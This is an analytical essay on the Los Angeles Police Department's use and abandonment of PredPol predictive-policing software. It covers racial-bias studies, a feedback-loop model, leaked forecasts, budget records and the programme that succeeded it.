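The study is reasonable evidence that replacing an analyst with the algorithm did not greatly change the racial make-up of arrests. It cannot show that the arrests were fair, because the analysts' maps came from the same department and largely the same records. If both methods were equally biased, the comparison would still show no difference. The three researchers, two of whom founded PredPol, acknowledged this and their lack of data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

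Jabri compared boxes that officers received with boxes they did not, which comes closer to measuring the effect of the patrols themselves. Racial disparities in arrests widened for both serious violent crimes and traffic incidents. For serious violent crimes, arrests of white people fell without a matching fall in arrests of Black people. In traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion, arrests of Black people appeared to rise. LAPD officers had similar freedom to choose what to do in their boxes, so the same could have happened in Los Angeles, but nobody has run this comparison there.

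### Feedback loops

Ensign and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to work out when the feedback loop the coalition described would arise. In the model, one officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B, and an urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day the officer draws a ball to decide where to go, then puts it back. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes a return visit more likely.

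Suppose a visit has a 10 per cent chance of turning up a crime in A and an 11 per cent chance in B. A fair split would send the officer to A on 47.6 per cent of days. But if the urn counts only crimes that the officer discovers, the model eventually sends the officer to B every day.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the records wherever the officer happens to be. With both kinds of crime in the data, the long-run share of visits to A is:

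x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ]

- λ is A's share of all reported crime, here 10/21.
- κ is the total weight of reported crime divided by the weighted difference in discovered crime between B and A. The more the data depend on residents' reports, the larger κ is.

Putting the example's numbers into the formula shows how much the mix matters:

| Weight on crimes that police discover | Weight on crimes that residents report | Share of visits to A |
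|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% | 37.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 46.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 47.5% |
| 0% | 100% | 47.6% |

Ensign and colleagues correctly emphasised that reported crime does not remove the loop entirely, but very little of it remains in the lower rows. The LAPD's use of PredPol by 2019 belongs in those rows, because officers driving past a box for 30 seconds would rarely discover a car theft or break-in themselves.

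Patrols may even lower a box's ranking, because fewer reports come from it if they deter thieves. Jabri concluded that the direction of the feedback loop depends on the type of crime, since police presence reduced serious property crime but seemed to increase recorded traffic incidents. A runaway loop is a serious danger for software that forecasts drug offences, as the best-known simulation of PredPol did with Oakland data, but it is a weak argument against the LAPD's version.

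Data can be biased even without a feedback loop. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), from HRDAG, the human rights research group behind the Oakland simulation, argued that residents' reports have the same basic flaw as arrest records, because the share of crime recorded varies between neighbourhoods. Federal figures cited by The Markup support this. Victims reported less than a third of property crimes in 2020, and people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12 per cent less often than those earning $25,000 or less. White victims were also less likely than Black or Latino victims to report violent crime. If the income pattern holds for car crime in Los Angeles, PredPol would have put too many boxes in poor areas. But these are national figures for broad groups of crimes, and the racial gap concerns violent crime, which the LAPD did not use PredPol to forecast.

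### The leaked forecasts

Until 2021, outsiders had argued about PredPol's bias without seeing its forecasts. Then reporters followed a link on the LAPD's website to an unsecured online data store holding millions of them. The Markup (2021), working with the technology site Gizmodo, analysed 5.9 million forecasts for 38 police agencies. Los Angeles, the largest city in the sample, was covered from 15 February 2018 to 15 April 2020.

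The reporters counted the forecasts in each census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people, and compared the most-targeted 5 per cent with the city or county as a whole. In 32 of the 38 places, the most-targeted areas had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents. In 28, the least-targeted areas were whiter than average. In Los Angeles, the most-targeted neighbourhoods were poorer and more heavily Latino than the city overall. In one mostly white part of Northridge, every forecast fell on a block where almost all the residents were Latino.

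Across all 38 places, the link with race was fairly weak. The median correlation between the number of forecasts and a group's share of residents was 0.16 for Black people, 0.14 for Latino people and −0.26 for white people, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect correlation. Some forecast boxes covered shopping-centre car parks, and the method counted these as targeting whoever lived nearby.

MacDonald called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". He said that at least 20 departments' files included test forecasts generated after the departments had stopped using the software. The Markup had already removed forecasts from outside each department's dates of use, and MacDonald did not explain what was missing. His main reply was that some neighbourhoods got more boxes because their residents reported more crime.

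That reply may well be correct, and the reporters could not rule it out because they did not compare the forecasts with the amount of theft in each neighbourhood. They showed that the burden of patrols would fall unequally if officers followed the map. It is still unknown whether that burden was more unequal than theft in Los Angeles. Finding out would require a survey of theft victims in each neighbourhood, including those who never called the police.

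PredPol's founders had studied the unequal burden. In 2018, Mohler, Raje and colleagues accepted in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing* that a model of this kind could amplify biased arrests. The Markup reported their calculation that such a model would have given Latino neighbourhoods in Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white ones. They also devised a version that spread patrols more evenly but forecast less accurately, which the company did not adopt. MacDonald said this version would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods".

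Whether PredPol's forecasts protect people depends on what officers do in the areas it flags. In February 2019 an LAPD officer stopped Corey Moses, a Black man, for smoking in a non-smoking area by a train station in MacArthur Park, where PredPol had forecast a crime for that period. The officer found a warrant for an unpaid fare-evasion fine, and Moses spent the night in jail. The LAPD did not answer The Markup's questions about whether the forecast had brought the officer there.

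## Why the LAPD stopped: money, pressure or poor results

The Inspector General's doubts about PredPol had been public for 13 months when Chief Moore dropped the software, but Moore gave a financial reason. In a memo dated 15 April 2020, he cited the city's financial crisis, "the immediate freeze of new contractual agreements" and the mayor's instructions to every department to cut spending. The LAPD would therefore "immediately discontinue the use of PredPol". BuzzFeed News, which published these extracts, added that activists' concerns were not the reason, but that was the reporter's paraphrase, and Moore does not mention activists in the quoted text.

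Moore announced the decision to the Police Commission on 21 April, at a meeting on Zoom. According to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD will end controversial program that aimed to predict crime* (2020), he called it "a hard decision" and cited cost projections of "hundreds of thousands of dollars". He said he had to direct the money to "other more central activities". He still believed PredPol's underlying principles were valid and did not concede that it had failed. He planned to look at other systems that crime analysts had for identifying where crime was occurring.

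Khan, who was also on the call, credited "the hard work of community folks" and told the commissioners, "This is community power that shows we can dismantle it". Each man had a reason to prefer his own account, since a police chief gains little by saying that protesters changed his mind and an organiser needs supporters to believe that organising works.

### The cost of software that had been free

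A year before Moore spoke of hundreds of thousands of dollars, the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General wrote that the LAPD was getting PredPol for free. The only expense it mentioned was the PredPol dashboard that Palantir maintained, and the Palantir contract did not list a separate price for it.

Dropping free software saves no money, so Moore's explanation makes sense only if the LAPD would have had to pay to keep PredPol, and it probably would have. "Cost projections" and "finding that money" describe a future expense that nobody has budgeted for, and a freeze on new contracts would affect PredPol only if the LAPD needed a new contract to keep it. The free arrangement had most likely run out or was about to. If the LAPD still had free months left, money would be a much weaker explanation for stopping immediately.

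This remains an inference, because there seems to be no public contract or price quote that would settle it. Government Technology reported that PredPol declined to disclose its prices and had offered the product to some departments on a trial basis.

The sum Moore mentioned is believable. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, lists what some small cities paid. In California, Milpitas signed a three-year contract for $37,000, and nearby Mountain View spent more than $60,000 between 2013 and 2018. Each city has about 80,000 people and paid roughly $12,000 a year. Los Angeles has nearly 50 times as many residents, so at the same price per person it would have paid almost $600,000 a year. A large customer could expect a discount, but Los Angeles could still have paid hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

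### What the crisis did to the police budget

The city was short of money. On 20 April, the day before Moore's announcement, Mayor Garcetti proposed furloughing nearly 16,000 civilian workers, equivalent to a 10 per cent pay cut. The city had lowered its sales tax forecast from $635 million to $557 million and planned to draw $190 million from its reserves to get through the current year, as the Los Angeles Times' *Street repairs, tree trimming, graffiti removal face cuts under Garcetti budget plan* (2020) reported. Department heads had been looking for savings before the pandemic because labour costs were rising.

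Garcetti nevertheless proposed more money for the police. The City of Los Angeles' *FY 2020-21 Blue Book Volume II* shows the LAPD's budget rising by 7.12 per cent, from $1.734 billion to $1.857 billion. The proposed increase of $123 million raises the question of how the department could not afford PredPol.

The City of Los Angeles' *2020-21 Supporting Information Book* lists police pay adjustments of $96.2 million and $37.1 million, which together exceed the whole increase in the police budget. The other changes therefore amounted to a net cut of about $10 million. Technology contracts faced a particularly large cut. The city had budgeted $3.64 million for the LAPD's "systems support" contracts in 2019–20 and expected to spend $4.69 million, but it proposed only $2.39 million for the following year. It is unclear whether that budget line would have covered PredPol.

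Even so, $600,000 is about 0.03 per cent of the LAPD's budget. In a letter of 23 April, Moore told the City Council's budget committee that the mayor's proposal "funds our most critical needs" and would continue the replacement of ageing technology. He regretted losing 130 civilian posts to a hiring freeze and the equivalent of another 190 to furloughs, but did not mention PredPol (Los Angeles Police Department, 2020). He could probably have found the money if he had thought the software essential, so the shortage better explains why he had to decide that April than why he dropped PredPol.

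The budget shortage also does not explain why the LAPD never resumed using PredPol's forecasts. In July 2020 the City Council approved $1.71 billion for the police, well below Garcetti's proposal. By the following April the mayor was asking for $1.76 billion, an increase of 3 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Garcetti’s proposed city budget increases spending for LAPD by 3%* (2021). PredPol was still in business at the time.

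### Whether the protests forced the decision

Operation LASER is the best evidence that criticism could end an LAPD programme. The Los Angeles Times reported that Moore and other leaders decided to end LASER in April 2019, the day after the police commissioners questioned the department's data-driven strategies. The city had no fiscal emergency at the time that could explain the decision.

But the same comparison suggests that pressure does not fully explain why PredPol ended. Both programmes had the same critics, unfavourable review and chief, yet Moore gave up only one. He kept PredPol through the academics' letters and the row over the donation, and in October the commission backed his plan to revise its rules. Five weeks before the memo, Khan was still complaining that the commissioners had chosen to "completely reject" the academics' concerns. By the coalition's own account, then, the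 campaign had not changed the commissioners' minds by that point, and the big change in the next five weeks was the pandemic.

The nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd could not have prompted the decision either, because they began in late May, more than a month after Moore's memo. They may have made it harder to bring PredPol back.

Supporters of the coalition's account can reply that officials rarely credit protesters and that a budget crisis offers a convenient excuse. That is possible, but showing it would take evidence such as an internal email from before the pandemic in which LAPD leaders discussed dropping PredPol because of the controversy. The correspondence with Brantingham that the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition sued for in 2021 might have contained such a message. Without one, the theory is hard to test because it is consistent with almost anything Moore could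 have said.

Protests and budget pressure also do not easily explain why the LAPD ended its use of PredPol but still had a contract with Palantir in July 2020. The coalition opposed both companies and was then still demanding that the city cancel the Palantir contract. The LAPD may have found Palantir's software more useful than PredPol's patrol maps.

### Departments that left because PredPol did not help

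Several other police departments had already decided that the forecasts were not worth having. NACDL compiled their reasons:

| Department | What it paid | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto, California | Not listed | Got no value from it in three years |
| Mountain View, California | More than $60,000, 2013–2018 | Mixed results |
| Milpitas, California | $37,000 contract for three years, ended after one | Benefit too small to justify the cost |
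| Rio Rancho, New Mexico | Not listed | Learned nothing it did not already know |
| Hagerstown, Maryland | $15,000 a year | A study found it ineffective, with data skewed by crimes reported at a police station |

The Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mountain View, Palo Alto police dabbled with crime prediction software* likewise reported that neither California department had found the software useful. In Plainfield, New Jersey, Captain David Guarino told The Markup, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all."

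None of these departments seems to have faced a campaign like the one in Los Angeles. NACDL did record opposition in other cities. It says Pittsburgh suspended its programme because of concern about racial bias, and it lists political bans in Oakland, New Orleans and Santa Cruz. Its entries are only a sentence or two long, so they may leave out a small local protest. Still, they make it likely that disappointment alone was enough to end PredPol in some places.

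Santa Cruz, one of the first cities to use the software, is harder to classify. According to KQED's *Are California Police Departments Quietly Backing Away from Predictive Policing?*, its police dropped predictive policing in 2017 under a new chief, Andy Mills, who favoured a more community-focused approach. But Government Technology described the department as still trying out PredPol after the 2018 sale of HunchLab, a rival to PredPol. The city council banned predictive policing in June 2020, with Mills's support.

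Poor results cannot have been decisive in Los Angeles while the software was free, or Moore would have dropped it when the Inspector General published the review in March 2019. The small departments paid for it, so they had a reason each year to ask what they got for their money, while the LAPD could keep a tool whose benefit it could not measure. Once Moore expected to have to pay, the lack of evidence mattered much more, because he would have had to justify new spending during a hiring freeze.

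### How the explanations fit together

Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University who wrote a book on data-driven policing, combined the explanations, telling KQED that after ten years and "enough public pressure and community concern, it was an easy decision". Moore had called the decision hard. Techdirt's *LAPD's Failed Predictive Policing Program The Latest COVID-19 Victim* (2020) gave the campaign no credit: "Activists didn't kill it. Neither did the LAPD's oversight." In Techdirt's view, the department was only shelving PredPol until it could afford it again.

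Neither Techdirt nor Ferguson offered inside knowledge of Moore's reasoning, and Techdirt relied on the BuzzFeed News report. They disagree less than they appear to, because Techdirt mainly addressed what led to the decision that April, while Ferguson mainly addressed why the software was so easy to give up.

Techdirt is probably right that the financial crisis was the immediate cause. The memo, the timing and Moore's refusal to drop PredPol in 2019 all support this. Without the crisis, the LAPD would most likely have kept using PredPol that spring under the rules the commission had just approved.

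Ferguson is persuasive about why the decision was easy. By April 2020, keeping PredPol meant more hostile hearings, more letters from academics and a promised set of periodic reports on a tool with no proven benefit. Pressure and poor results are also hard to separate, because the coalition had helped to obtain the review that showed the LAPD's figures were unreliable. Moore would have had a better case for paying for PredPol if the department could still have quoted a 7.4 per cent fall in crime unchallenged.

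The return that Techdirt expected did not happen, and several things could have prevented it. The council cut the police budget that July, the protests of 2020 made any new police technology more controversial, and the company moved away from forecasting in 2021. The coalition's opposition probably also made a new contract politically riskier. However, Los Angeles had no formal barrier like the Santa Cruz ban, and Moore's memo would not have stopped a later chief from buying similar software.

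### What replaced PredPol

The LAPD was already planning other ways to choose small areas for patrol before the money ran short. It published its handbook for Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing on 20 April 2020, the day before Moore told the commission about PredPol, but it had been working towards something similar for over a year. In March 2019 it told the Inspector General that it intended to adopt "precision policing", which combined intensive crime analysis with neighbourhood work. The following month, according to MyNewsLA, Moore proposed looking for a way to identify "micro" hot spots of about 500 by 500 feet, which is also the size of a PredPol box.

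On 14 July the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2020) sent the Police Commission a letter opposing the new framework. The coalition said the LAPD would collect information on everyone on parole or probation, with a warrant or with a previous conviction, and then pick them out for closer surveillance. It called this a reorganised version of LASER's Chronic Offender Program. If that description is accurate, the framework was more intrusive in this respect than PredPol, which did not name individuals. It would also have been broader than the reform the LAPD had outlined in 2019, which covered only people with a history of serious violent crime and included a right of appeal.

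The coalition also checked the handbook's footnotes. The LAPD had written that research suggested "targeted supervision" would reduce reoffending. According to the coalition, the federal study it cited only measured how often people were rearrested after prison and did not test any police tactic. This criticism is damaging because the department was presenting the framework as a better-informed successor to the old programmes.

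The coalition argued that the LAPD had merely renamed hot spots "micro geographic locations". It traced the supporting research to 2011 and earlier, and noted that the people consulted included George Tita, who had worked on PredPol's algorithm. That claim is overstated if analysts, rather than a company's algorithm, now chose the places, because the city could at least ask an analyst to explain a choice. The difference would not have satisfied the coalition, which opposed location-based policing by any method.

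The handbook also covered "collective efficacy", meaning how much neighbours trust one another and how willing they are to step in when something is wrong. The coalition said the LAPD would judge this partly from signs of disorder such as rubbish, empty lots and abandoned cars. It warned that police would treat poverty as a sign of crime and send more patrols to poor areas. The coalition demanded that the commission halt the framework, cancel the Palantir contract and end all policing based on lists of offenders or locations.

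The following year, Bhuiyan reported in the Guardian article *LAPD Ended Predictive Policing Programs amid Public Outcry* (2021) that the new effort shared many of the old programmes' flaws.

The LAPD's newer acquisitions include drones and licence-plate readers. In February 2026 the Police Commission unanimously accepted a $2.1 million donation to expand the use of drones as "first responders" (LAist, *LAPD approves $2.1 million to expand use of drones as 'first responders'*, 2026). Two months earlier, a committee of the Los Angeles City Council (2025) had approved a $35,000 gift of plate-reading cameras for the Wilshire area. The coalition had demanded an end to both technologies in its July 2020 letter. In April 2026 it posted on its website Flock Safety's *2025 MOU* (2026), an agreement for plate-reading cameras with a contract total of $0.00.
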